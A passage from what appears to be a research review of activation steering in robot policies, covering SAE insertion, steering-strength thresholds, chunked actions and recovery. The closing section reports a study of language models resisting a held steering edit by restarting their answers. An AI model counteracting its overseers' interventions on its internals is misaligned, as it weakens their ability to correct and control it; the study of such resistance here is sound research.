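Grant and colleagues conclude that VLA models learn *coordinate-bound motor programs*, movements tied to places on the table rather than objects. They use this to explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. The injection is weaker evidence about the unedited model than it looks, because it overwrites the last layers of the expert. Hardly any computation remains between the recording and the motor commands, so the edit almost guarantees that the robot replays the recorded movement. Without the edit, the policy did go to the object's new position.

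The experiment does show that activations near the output specify a movement to a place, and no longer an object to look for. It also shows how an edit can break the feedback loop between the camera images and the arm's commands. After the edit, new images can hardly influence the commands, so the arm can't correct for a block that has moved.

Grant and colleagues tested a smaller edit in the vision-language part of the model. In scenes that offered several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. They computed the average difference between the activations for the two texts and added this direction to the instruction tokens at an early layer. The chosen task succeeded in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 when they added a random direction of the same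 size. The expert still received current images, so it could aim at the objects' actual positions. The test doesn't show whether the added direction could override a real instruction for a different task.

### Does a sparse autoencoder change the robot before anyone edits a feature?

Inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) barely affected Das and colleagues' quadrotors, but it can make a robot arm fail every task. The table shows success rates in simulation when an SAE's output replaces a layer's activations, with no features changed.

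| Source | Where the SAE was inserted | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, layers 0, 16 and 24 | 68% | 0–0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 35% |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, action expert, four layers | 96% | 96–97% |
| Grant and colleagues | π0.5, action expert, all 18 layers in turn | 90% | 81% |
| Grant and colleagues | π0.5, same layers, one averaged code for all tokens | 90% | 3% |

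At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet no rollout succeeded. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors shift some of the chosen bins, and that these shifts compound over the rollout. In typical failures, the commands shrink almost to zero and the arm stops. The next image looks the same as the last one, so the model issues the same tiny command again. This policy does not recover from the stall, although nothing in the environment prevents the arm from moving.

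The different results for π0.5 show that the outcome depends on the SAE as well as the robot model. The two groups trained SAEs of different sizes and tested different sets of layers. Averaging over tokens severely hurt performance in π0.5, probably because its 50 action tokens represent different moments of the movement. But in X-VLA, another flow-matching model, the averaged version did better than the ordinary one, with 80% success against 51%.

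Jin and colleagues avoid the reconstruction error when they edit features. If z is the list of features and z′ the edited list, they compute

h′ = h + decode(z′) − decode(z).

Without a change to the features, the last two terms cancel and the activations stay exactly as they were.

They chose features by looking for recurring events, such as a grasp or a release. A program finds the points needed to approximate the hand's path with straight lines, groups similar points from different rollouts, and scores each feature by how sharply its activation changes there. Setting one high-scoring feature to zero at the last layer of OpenVLA lowered success from 68% to 49% on average, while doing the same to random features had no effect. In the vision-language part of π0.5, removing single features had little effect. In its action expert, removing high-scoring features lowered success by 81 to 96 percentage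 points, but removing features that were just very active lowered it at least as much.

High-scoring features weren't specific to one task either. Jin and colleagues selected 30 features in each model for events in particular tasks, then suppressed each one in its own task and in another. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in the features' own tasks and 17.3 points in the other tasks. Many of these features probably contribute to movements that the tasks share, such as reaching and lifting.

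### Changes that a success rate doesn't show

An edit can change the arm's path without making the task fail. Among OpenVLA rollouts that succeeded both with and without the edit, removing a high-scoring feature moved the path by 4.5 cm on average, compared with 1.8 cm for random features.

Jin and colleagues also made π0.5 lift a bowl higher by multiplying a single feature in the action expert by 1.5. The highest point of the lift rose by 6.1 cm in one task and, with a different feature, by 7.2 cm in another. All 50 of these rollouts succeeded. Each feature stood out among the six tested on its task, but one of them came from the random sample, so these results are little evidence that the ranking finds effective features.

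In a separate test with new start positions, amplifying another feature to 1.5 times its normal activation raised the lift by 0.9 cm, and amplifying it to twice normal raised the lift by 0.6 cm. Removing the feature lowered the lift by 14 cm, and all 30 rollouts failed. Amplifying it didn't raise the lift when the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl, so the feature could adjust a movement the policy was already making but couldn't start one.

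Swann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, had more success steering the choice of object. They use activation statistics to distinguish features that work across situations from features tied to memorised situations. According to Grant and colleagues, features of π0.5 could steer which object a real arm chose when it had no instruction. As with the filler text, this doesn't show what a feature can do against a competing instruction.

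The timing of an edit also matters. Jin and colleagues took 12 simulated tasks and start positions from which the unedited π0.5 had succeeded, and removed one high-scoring feature for different periods:

| Period without the feature | Success |
|---|---|
| The last 10 steps before the usual finish | 84% |
| The last 30 steps before the usual finish | 71% |
| An earlier 30 steps, when the feature was most active | 58% |
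| The whole rollout | 17% |

Removing a random feature for the last 30 steps left success at 92%. Removal during the earlier period reduced success more than removal during the later period of the same length, but the researchers had chosen the earlier period because the feature was highly active then, so timing may not be the reason. In one task, removing even the random feature reduced success to 27%. Some failures may therefore come from difficult tasks in which the policy doesn't reliably repeat its earlier success.

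In GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues found that removing features only early in a rollout was almost as harmful as removing them throughout. The success rate was 70.3% with early removal and 69.5% with removal throughout, compared with about 86% when the features were removed only in the middle or only at the end. If the three periods caused failures independently, removing the features throughout should have reduced success to about 52%. Because actual success was higher, the same rollouts probably tend to fail whichever period the edit covers. An early mistake may already have determined their outcome.

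### Moving without looking, and running out of time

With many VLA models, the robot carries out commands in chunks. Jin and colleagues' real robot arm received 30 commands per second, and π0.5 generated a new chunk after every 50. The arm therefore moved for about 1.7 seconds between observations, and the model observed the table only six times in a full rollout of 300 steps.

Suppose each command specifies how far the hand should move, and an edit adds 1 mm to every command. After a chunk of 50 commands, the hand is 5 cm off. If the policy instead measured the hand's position at every step and corrected 10% of the error each time, the error would level off at about 1 cm. If the commands in a chunk were target positions, an error of 1 mm in each would leave the hand only 1 mm off.

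The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues proved for long chunks doesn't apply here, because a hand that has moved 5 cm too far doesn't drift back. If the hand closes beside the object, the robot lifts an empty hand for the rest of the chunk, and the policy can't respond until it receives the next image.

Chunks also make the timing of an edit less precise. If a researcher switches the edit on just after the model has produced a chunk, it has no effect until the arm has finished those commands. An edit that is on for a single call to the model can influence the next 1.7 seconds. An edit meant to last ten steps may therefore fall between two calls and have no effect, or it may last five times as long as planned.

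Most robot tests also have a time limit, which can turn a recoverable delay into a failure. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the unedited π0.5 placed a bowl on a plate in 97 steps, and the limit was 220. Suppose each missed grasp adds 40 steps and an edit makes the robot miss half its grasps. The robot can miss three times and still finish, so about 6% of rollouts fail. With a limit of 120 steps, the same edit would make half of them fail, because the robot wouldn't have time to recover from even one miss.

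Rollouts can also fail in different ways. When Grant and colleagues injected activations from another task into the action expert of SmolVLA, a smaller model, the arm reached for the wrong places, but when they injected them into the vision-language part, the arm stalled until time ran out. Both count as failures in the success rate, but a stalled arm usually leaves the objects where they were, while one that reaches for the wrong place may knock them over.

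## Why can a stronger edit do almost nothing and then change everything?

A robot may carry out its task as usual after a researcher doubles the steering strength, then fail most of the time after a second doubling. This can happen even if the network's output changes smoothly. The robot's preference can shift gradually until it chooses a different action, its corrections can reach their limit, or a slightly different path can take it past the other side of a branch point. If the dynamics are chaotic, the result may also rise and fall irregularly as the strength increases.

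### When a shift in preference flips a choice

A network that chooses among a few actions gives each one a score, called a logit. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Suppose the unedited logit for "forward" is 4 higher than the one for "back", and each unit of steering strength reduces this margin by 1. An agent that samples its actions then goes back with probability

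1 / (1 + e^(4 − α)).

An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit doesn't change its choice until α passes 4. OpenVLA picks its command bins this way.

For the sampling agent, the effect of an edit on a rollout depends on whether the agent can reverse a step. The table compares a task in which the agent must choose the original action in all ten decisions with a walk through a corridor. In the corridor, the agent starts in the middle, ten squares from an exit at each end, and chooses "forward" or "back" at every step until it leaves.

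| Steering strength α | One decision goes the other way | At least one of ten decisions goes the other way | The walk ends at the other exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 17% | practically never |
| 1.4 | 6.9% | 51% | practically never |
| 3 | 27% | 96% | 0.005% |
| 3.8 | 45% | over 99% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 4.2 | 55% | over 99.9% | 88% |

Being able to walk back protects the agent from weak edits, but it also makes the eventual change more abrupt. If the agent can't correct a mistake, half the rollouts fail at about α = 1.4, although a single decision still goes the original way 93% of the time. In the corridor, where it can walk back, hardly anything changes up to α = 3, and then the agent's usual exit switches as α increases by about 0.4. The switch is this sharp because the odds of leaving by one exit rather than the other are the odds of a single step raised to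 the tenth power. With 100 squares on each side, the switch would happen within a range of about 0.04.

Real rollouts contain decisions with different margins. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action and can't undo mistakes fails once α exceeds the smallest margin on its path. If that smallest margin ranges from 2 to 6 across start positions, the success rate falls steadily from 100% at α = 2 to zero at α = 6. Each start position still switches from success to failure at a single strength.

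The margin needn't shrink by the same amount for each unit of strength either. In the maze, Turner's corner vector attracted the agent to the corner at strengths up to 10 and drove it away at 20. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical study of language models, says that weak steering fails to change behaviour, strong steering harms performance, and people currently find a suitable strength by ad hoc tuning.

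### When a correction reaches its limit

Like the motor in the earlier tilt example, a driver can counteract a steady push only up to a limit. Suppose an edit moves a car b centimetres to the side at every step, and the driver removes 10% of the car's displacement per step, up to a maximum of m = 1 cm. If b is below m, the displacement levels off at 10b. If b is above m, the correction eventually reaches its limit, and the displacement then keeps growing by b − m per step.

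| Push per step (b) | Displacement after 100 steps | Displacement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.9 cm | 9 cm | 9 cm |
| 1.1 cm | 18 cm | 108 cm |
| 1.5 cm | 55 cm | 505 cm |
| 2 cm | 103 cm | 1,003 cm |

Raising the push from 0.9 to 1.1 cm doubles the displacement after 100 steps but multiplies it by 12 after 1,000. A longer test therefore makes the threshold look sharper. If the edge of the road is 50 cm from the car's usual line, a push of 1.1 cm takes the car off the road after 423 steps, so a test of 400 steps would count every rollout as a success.

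The growth in this example is linear because the car stays where the push moves it, whereas the pole's tilt grows exponentially once its motor reaches its limit. Random disturbances also lower the threshold in practice, because countering a gust of wind uses some of the same limited correction.

The limit may come from a weak motor or from the policy. In OpenVLA, each number in a command has a highest and a lowest bin, which caps how large a correction the policy can make. A strong enough edit could even make an extreme bin score highest in every state, so that the policy couldn't correct at all.

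The success rate may not drop until the edit reaches the threshold. The car in the table completes every trip at both 0.5 cm and 0.9 cm, but its driver uses half of the available correction at 0.5 cm and 90% at 0.9 cm. Measuring how much correction the policy uses would therefore predict the failure better than counting successes.

### When rollouts split at a branch point

A small shift can have a large effect if it moves the agent across the boundary between two outcomes. Suppose a robot hand must pass a post on the left or right, and then reaches a box 20 cm from the post on that side. Without an edit, the hand approaches an average of 3 cm to the left of the post, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Each unit of steering strength moves the hand 1 cm to the right.

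The share of rollouts that pass the post on the right rises from 2% at α = 1 to 16% at α = 2, 50% at α = 3 and 84% at α = 4. The average end position moves smoothly from the left box towards the right one, and at α = 3 it lies exactly at the post, where no rollout ends. If the hand's approach varied by only 1 mm, the share passing on the right would jump from 2% at α = 2.8 to 98% at α = 3.2.

A smooth curve of averages is therefore poor evidence that the edit changes each rollout gradually. A researcher can check this by running the same start positions with the same random draws at several edit strengths and comparing the individual end positions.

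Timing can have the same effect. A delivery robot might usually reach a lift five steps before the doors close. An edit that slows it by four steps doesn't change when it reaches the next floor, because the robot spends less time waiting inside. If the edit slows it by six steps, the robot misses the lift and may have to wait another 60 steps.

### Three steering strengths on a robot arm

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested several fixed strengths on OpenVLA as baselines for controllers that adjust the strength during a rollout. They used four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran each task 20 times per setting, so every percentage below is an average over 800 rollouts.

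The edit sets ten selected neurons to a constant, called the coefficient, in each forward pass. One series of tests was meant to make the hand move higher, and the other to make it move faster.

| Coefficient | Task success, height steering | Task success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |

With height steering, the differences in success between no edit and edit strengths of 5 and 10 could be due to chance, but above 10 success falls by 44 percentage points. With speed steering, success starts to fall at a lower strength, and the decline is almost complete at 20.

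The stronger edits didn't reliably produce the intended movement either. At a strength of 20, the hand was lower on average than without an edit in all four groups of tasks. Its average speed fell from 14.2 to 10.2 cm/s in one group and from 17.5 to 11.9 cm/s in another, but rose slightly in the other two.

These averages seem to leave out failed rollouts. For one of the adaptive controllers on the group of long tasks, weighting the paper's average height for each task by its number of successes gives 0.804 m, exactly the published figure. Weighting all ten tasks equally gives 0.829 m. If the speeds at 20 were averaged the same way, the two decreases come from only five and two successful rollouts, out of 200 each.

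The average hand height for the group of long tasks also doesn't match any single task. Without an edit, the hand averages between 0.55 and 0.60 m in five of the tasks and between 1.03 and 1.16 m in the other five, but the published group average is 0.83 m. At a coefficient of 20, the group average falls to 0.72 m, and only 10% of rollouts succeed. If most of those successes came from the five low tasks, the group average would fall even if the hand moved no lower in any task.

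Including failed rollouts in the averages causes a different problem. A robot that fails keeps going until its time runs out, so long pauses or repeated attempts count towards its average speed and height. Babu and colleagues also use a measure that adds up the hand's height above a threshold over the whole rollout, so a longer rollout can score higher even if the hand is no higher. With X-VLA, a coefficient of 20 raised this measure from 162 to 627, although the average height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.020 m. Success fell from 59% to 25%.

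In a different set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 collection, speed steering at 20 raised the average speed of OpenVLA's hand from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, while the success rate fell from 40% to 14.9%.

The edit may also push the arm in several directions at once, rather than only upwards or forwards, because it sets a high value for all the neurons that Babu and colleagues selected by their resemblance to six words: up, down, left, right, forward and backward. And because the edit overwrites activations, a coefficient of 0 would silence the ten neurons rather than leave them unchanged. Raising the coefficient from 5 to 20 therefore doesn't mean the change to the activations becomes four times as large.

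With only three strengths tested, we can't tell whether success drops suddenly. In height steering, success could fall steadily by 4.4 points per unit as the coefficient rises from 10 to 20, or it could collapse at 12 or 19. Measuring the single-step effect at more strengths would help show whether the network's output changes abruptly or the closed loop turns a gradual change into failures.

The failures that Babu and colleagues describe resemble branch points. In one task, strong steering lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into. In another, an edit meant to raise the hand left it lower than without the edit, because the arm often failed to grasp the first object and so never lifted anything.

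### Finding the threshold

A more precise experiment would measure the strength at which a given share of rollouts fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) does this with changes to a policy's weights. The researchers make 64 randomly altered copies of each policy and increase the size of the alterations until half the copies can no longer solve the task.

How large an alteration a policy can tolerate depends considerably on how failure is defined. Policies trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights, tolerated alterations 2.2 to 5.7 times larger than policies trained with PPO did, depending on the cut-off for failure. For an activation edit, it would be sensible to report the strengths at which 10%, 50% and 90% of rollouts fail, since a single threshold doesn't show how sharply the failure rate rises.

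The number of test rollouts matters too. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer robot policies by damping directions in activation space that are typical of failures. They multiply the activations by

(1 − β) × I + β × C,

where I leaves everything unchanged, C is the complete filter, and β is a strength between 0 and 1. If C shrinks a direction to 10% of its size, β = 0.3 shrinks it to 73%. Even with this built-in maximum, Miao and colleagues warn that full strength can be too aggressive.

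The method uses 15 rollouts per task to build the filter and choose its settings, and 30 new ones for testing. It raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on real robots. But if an edit strength causes failure in 10% of rollouts, there is about a one-in-five chance that 15 rollouts will include no such failure. Tuning on a small set can therefore lead to a helpful strength without showing how close it is to a harmful one.

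### When the return is not a smooth function of strength

In the examples so far, a rollout's outcome changes at one or a few edit strengths. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that the return can be far more irregular. They study how the expected return J depends on a policy's parameters θ, such as its weights and biases, when the policy, environment and reward are continuous and nothing is random.

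Suppose a small change to the parameters causes a small deviation of size δ, which grows by a factor of e^λ per step, where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. The deviation becomes large after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The discount factor has by then reduced the weight of each reward to

γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^p, with p = −ln γ / λ.

Wang and colleagues prove that if deviations grow faster than the discount shrinks the rewards (λ > −ln γ), the return changes by at most a constant times ‖θ′ − θ‖^p, where ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the size of the parameter change. If deviations grow more slowly than that, p is 1, so halving the parameter change halves the bound.

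Young and Pugeault measured an exponent of roughly λ = 0.16 for some walking robots. With that λ and γ = 0.99, p is about 0.063, so a researcher would have to make the parameter change about 60,000 times smaller to halve the limit. With the same λ and γ = 0.9, the change would have to be only about three times smaller.

This is a limit and not a prediction of the actual difference. If the reward is the same everywhere, the return stays constant however chaotic the motion is. Wang and colleagues also give worst-case examples in which the limit has the right exponent. A simplified version has a single state s that starts at 0 and follows

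s′ = the smaller of 1 and 1.1s + α.

Without an edit, s stays at 0. With α = 0.001 it reaches 1 after 49 steps, and with α = 0.000001 after 121. The average of s over time, with a discount factor of 0.99, is 0.68 for the stronger edit and 0.33 for the weaker one. An edit a thousand times weaker still has about half the effect because the threshold in this system is at zero strength.

This system is unstable but not chaotic, so the average increases steadily with α. In a chaotic system, the return can rise and fall many times between two nearby strengths. Wang and colleagues show this with the logistic map, where the return fluctuates sharply even within a very small range of the policy's parameter. The return becomes more irregular as γ approaches 1.

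### Can a steering vector produce such a curve?

Adding a constant steering vector is the same as changing a layer's bias, so the edited policies lie on a straight line through parameter space as α increases. The limit of Wang and colleagues applies along this line if their assumptions hold, but the return may not be irregular in every direction. For example, the return doesn't change at all if v has no effect on the later layers' output.

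Their own experiments also change the weights along straight lines. They gave small neural networks random weights, estimated the direction in which training would change those weights, and calculated the return at many closely spaced points along that direction. For an inverted pendulum, the curve of returns was almost straight. For an acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum with a motor, it became more jagged as γ increased. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, it was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and very irregular at 0.99.

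They also measured how the variance of the return depends on the size σ of random parameter changes. For a smooth function, the variance is proportional to σ², and the pendulum's exponent was 1.98. The acrobot's exponent at γ = 0.9 was about 0.86 (2p, with p = 0.43), so halving σ reduced the variance by a factor of only about 1.8, compared with 4 for a smooth function.

These networks hadn't learned their tasks, so the experiments don't show how trained policies behave, but other studies find similar sensitivity after training. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varies a single parameter of a trained policy that makes a humanoid walk. Measured over 1,000 steps, performance has many peaks and jumps as the parameter changes, some of them because the simulation stops when the humanoid falls. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Optimization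 in a Noisy Neighborhood* that a single training update can lead to a wide range of returns.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) shows the contrast between single steps and rollouts most clearly. It changed the parameters of an imitation-learning policy along two directions and tested a 201 by 201 grid of versions. The error in predicting the expert's actions varied almost linearly across the grid, but the reward in rollouts was extremely sensitive to the changes, and good and bad policies lay very close together. A test on recorded actions would not have revealed these differences in reward. The two directions came from training updates, so error and reward may change differently under a steering vector.

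Several conditions determine whether the result carries over to an edited agent:

- The theorem concerns infinitely long rollouts. Wang and colleagues note that the return over a fixed number of steps is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. It can still be extremely steep. With λ = 0.16, a deviation can grow about 3,000-fold in 50 steps, and over 1,000 steps the growth factor has 70 digits until the deviation reaches its maximum. The curve would then look smooth only at differences in strength too small for a computer to represent.
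- The policy's commands must change continuously with α. An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit can have a return that is constant over a range of strengths and then jumps.
- If there are finitely many states and the agent samples from smoothly changing probabilities, its expected return is smooth. The corridor with two exits is an example, even though its curve is steep.

Noise in a policy's commands can also smooth the return. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) treats this noise as a filter that removes rapid fluctuations. Suppose the return rises and falls once for every 0.01 change in a command. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 leaves these fluctuations at 82% of their original size in the expected return, while 0.005 leaves them at less than 1%. Too much noise also hides a narrow range of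 good commands, and training Hopper to stand failed with both too little noise and too much.

The noise smooths only the average return, though. In the 2023 experiments, the return from single random rollouts was jagged even for the stable pendulum. A researcher who runs only one noisy rollout at each edit strength could mistake ordinary randomness for a chaotic response to the edit.

### When a stronger edit has a proportionally stronger effect

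If the dynamics are stable and the agent crosses no branch point, its trajectory can respond gradually to an edit. The car in the earlier example settles 1 cm from its usual line for every 0.1 cm of push. If the nearest obstacle is 5 cm from that line, a researcher can place the car anywhere between the two with a push of up to 0.5 cm. The response stops being proportional at the obstacle, before the driver's correction reaches its limit.

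Young and Pugeault found that trained SAC and TD3 policies were stable in this way on simple tasks, where the rewards also converged again after a small disturbance. A single push should therefore have little effect on the total reward in those tasks, and a weak constant push should produce a limited offset. In their Walker test, however, changing the size of one tiny initial disturbance substantially changed the total reward.

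*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests that feedback can keep the response smooth in complicated robots too. It compares fixed sequences of motor commands with policies that react to the robot's state, using Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a humanoid. As episodes grew from 1 to 20 seconds, the landscape around the best fixed sequence became noisy or developed several peaks. The landscape around the best policy had a single, almost spherical peak. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the jagged humanoid curve, because a peak that looks round overall may still be rough at small scales.

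A graded response also appears in a navigation agent that sometimes reasons in words before it acts. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports how often steering made the agent reason:

| Steering strength | With the steering vector | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The frequency rises gradually, although each decision is a choice between reasoning and acting. These numbers fit an agent whose margin varies from one situation to the next. They don't show how strength affects the outcome of whole rollouts, since the physical trials used only a strength of 3. The success rate in those trials rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, but the operators switched the edit on only after the unedited robot had failed, so the edit could not have lowered the success rate.

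## When does a trained policy steer itself back?

A trained network can undo part of an edit in two ways. Within one forward pass, later layers may cancel some of the change before it reaches the output. Across steps, the edit takes the agent to a different state, and the policy may respond by going back. A test on recorded states runs the whole network, so it includes any cancelling by later layers, but it misses corrections across steps because they depend on what the agent observes after acting.

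### Repair within one forward pass

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that disable one part of a language model and measure how the rest responds. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer, which passes information between words, with outputs from unrelated prompts. They then tracked the logit, or raw score, of the word the model would otherwise have chosen. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to that word, and some late layers that normally lower its logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and could have produced such backups.

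Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar repair in several models after disabling single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot from word to word, and sometimes overshot. Possibly 30% of it came from rescaling rather than a learned reaction. The network rescales its activations to a standard size before the output, so when one contribution disappears, the others grow.

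With a steering vector, this rescaling can instead weaken what the network had already computed. If the activations have length 10 and the vector adds 10 at right angles to them, the total length is 14.1. Rescaling back to 10 then shrinks the original activations by 29%.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even when nothing is disabled, each layer's output tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

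The next layer's response depended on the direction of the change. Along some directions, it added about −1 times the change, which would almost completely cancel a steering vector v. Along others, it added about 0.5 times the change, which would turn v into 1.5v. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may explain why steering a language model can require extreme strengths, but they didn't test that explanation. They amplified the layer's own output, and the next layer may respond differently to an added steering vector.

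This kind of repair can weaken an edit, but it doesn't correct for where the agent has already gone. If later layers cancelled 70% of an edit's effect on a command, a push of 1 cm per step would become 0.3 cm per step. Without any correction across steps, the agent would still be 30 cm off course after 100 steps.

### How training teaches a policy to return

To correct itself across steps, a policy needs an observation that shows the deviation and a learned response that reduces it. The environment must also allow the agent to go back.

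Reinforcement learning gives a policy practice at steering itself back, because the agent acts in the states its own mistakes lead to. Suppose a car often drifts to the edge of the road early in training. Runs in which it steers back earn more reward, so training makes steering back more likely. But the agent gets practice only with deviations that occur in training and affect the reward. Small differences grew in Young and Pugeault's walking robots, and the researchers attribute this partly to rewards that didn't depend on those differences.

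A policy cloned from clean demonstrations gets no such practice, but noisy demonstrations like those that Zhang and colleagues recommend can provide it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing the noise. The method trains a first policy and measures how the policy's commands differ from the demonstrator's. It then gives the noise the same pattern of directions as these errors, scales it to the error expected from the final policy, and repeats the process with new demonstrations. On a real robot reaching for objects in a cluttered space, the method performed 62% better on average than ordinary cloning.

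Noise that matches a policy's own mistakes may not prepare it for an edit. Suppose an arm typically errs by 1 cm sideways but only 1 mm in height. The demonstrations will then include many returns from sideways deviations but hardly any from a hand that is 1 cm too high. The policy may correct an edit that pushes the hand sideways but not one that raises it.

We therefore expect policies trained by reinforcement learning to recover from pushes like those in their training, and policies cloned from noisy demonstrations to recover from pushes within the range of the noise. Policies cloned from clean demonstrations should recover least well.

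A policy's ability to steer itself back doesn't protect against an edit that changes its goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector, going to the corner was no longer a mistake for the edited network to correct. If the agent took a wrong turn on the way, that ability would help it reach the corner.

### Robots restarted after something went wrong

According to *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), conventional VLA models learn mainly by imitating successful runs. If so, they should recover poorly, and two recent benchmarks suggest that they do.

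Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, replayed recorded actions to bring a simulated robot to a point where a run had gone wrong, then let a policy take over. On LIBERO, all six policies completed at least 85% of the tasks from normal starts, but the policy that was best at recovering did so in only 64.4% of trials. The policy with the highest success rate from normal starts, 98.8%, recovered in 48.0% of trials. The recovery rates depend on which points were tested, because the researchers kept only those from which four reference policies together recovered in 10% to 90% of trials.

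On a second set of tasks, policies recovered in 15% to 20% of trials from states produced by their own failures, while other policies recovered in 58% to 70% of trials from the same states. Many of the states were therefore recoverable, but the original policy lacked a suitable response. The comparison is biased against the original policy, since each state was included in the benchmark because that policy had already failed there.

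Liu and colleagues sorted 2,178 failures by how much the robot had to repair. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, completed 98.4% of one group of tasks from normal starts. After a failure, it succeeded in 56.4% of cases if it only had to retry an action, 25.1% if it first had to put an object right, and 7.9% if it had to clear an obstacle. This pattern was less regular in some other models.

The researchers also trained two models with human demonstrations of recovery. The table shows how often the models recovered from failures.

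| Task group | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.5 with recovery data | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with recovery data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 5.7% | 11.6% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Object | 26.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| Goal | 26.3% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| LIBERO-100 | 13.3% | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.6% |

The gains are mostly small, so the claim that corrective data makes a policy robust needs qualifying. A policy trained with Laskey and colleagues' noise learns to undo small departures from a path. But a robot that has knocked over a bowl needs a new sequence of actions, and 3,184 demonstrations may be too few to teach that.

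Recovery also became less frequent as the number of commands per chunk rose from 4 to 32. In a 520-step rollout, a policy using 32-command chunks observes the scene about 16 times, compared with 130 times for 4-command chunks. Long chunks may therefore hinder recovery from larger mistakes, even though they can keep small errors from growing.

### Releasing an edit and holding it

If an edit is applied only briefly, a correcting policy can erase the deviation, as in the scalar model when a < 1. If the edit stays on, it keeps adding to the deviation and also changes the network that has to correct it.

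Suppose a robot follows a line and, at each step, removes 20% of its displacement of x cm. If an edit adds 1 cm to every movement, the robot settles 5 cm from the line, where its correction cancels the added 1 cm. If an edit instead shifts the network's internal estimate of the robot's position by 5 cm, the robot also settles 5 cm from the line, but the network computes a displacement of zero there. Both edits produce the same movements, because removing 20% of (x − 5) is the same as removing 20% of x and adding 1.

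The fixed push and the wrong estimate have different effects once the policy corrects more strongly. If it removes 50% of the deviation per step, the fixed push moves the robot only 2 cm off the line, but the wrong estimate still moves it 5 cm. Training a policy to correct strongly may therefore protect it against edits to its commands but not against edits to its position estimate.

A policy with memory could learn to cancel even a constant push. Suppose the robot keeps a running total of its displacements and moves back by an extra 1% of that total at each step. The table shows its position if the edit adds 1 cm per step for 100 steps and then stops.

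| Time | Without a running total | With a running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps after the edit starts | 4.5 cm | 3.9 cm |
| 100 steps after the edit starts | 5.0 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 10 steps after the edit stops | 0.5 cm | −3.9 cm |
| 100 steps after the edit stops | 0.0 cm | 0.0 cm |

With the running total, the robot returns to the line while the edit is still on. When the edit stops, the running total still corrects for it, so the robot swings to the other side of the line. A researcher who saw only this swing might think the edit had the opposite effect.

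An edit that stays on can bias a real policy in ways the policy doesn't correct. Babu and colleagues say that a strong speed edit, applied constantly, kept the hand moving fast in cluttered scenes, where high speed disturbed the objects. However, their averages don't show a higher speed in every group of tasks.

A held edit can also lose its influence. In some of the steered rollouts that Miao and colleagues recorded, the activations returned to the course typical of unedited failures, and the robot failed. The policy may have counteracted the edit and gone back to its usual behaviour, which in this case was to fail. Or the robot may already have been in a bad state, and the activations merely reflected it.

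### A language model that starts its answer again

The most detailed study of resistance to a held edit is on language models, which also run in a closed loop because each word they write becomes part of their next input. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

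They asked a language model 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic by adding the direction of one SAE feature at every word. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

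The main measure is the share of all answers in which the model starts again and ends with a better attempt. It was 3.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and below 1% for the other four models. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of those improved. Without steering, none of the models started again in 7,892 answers.

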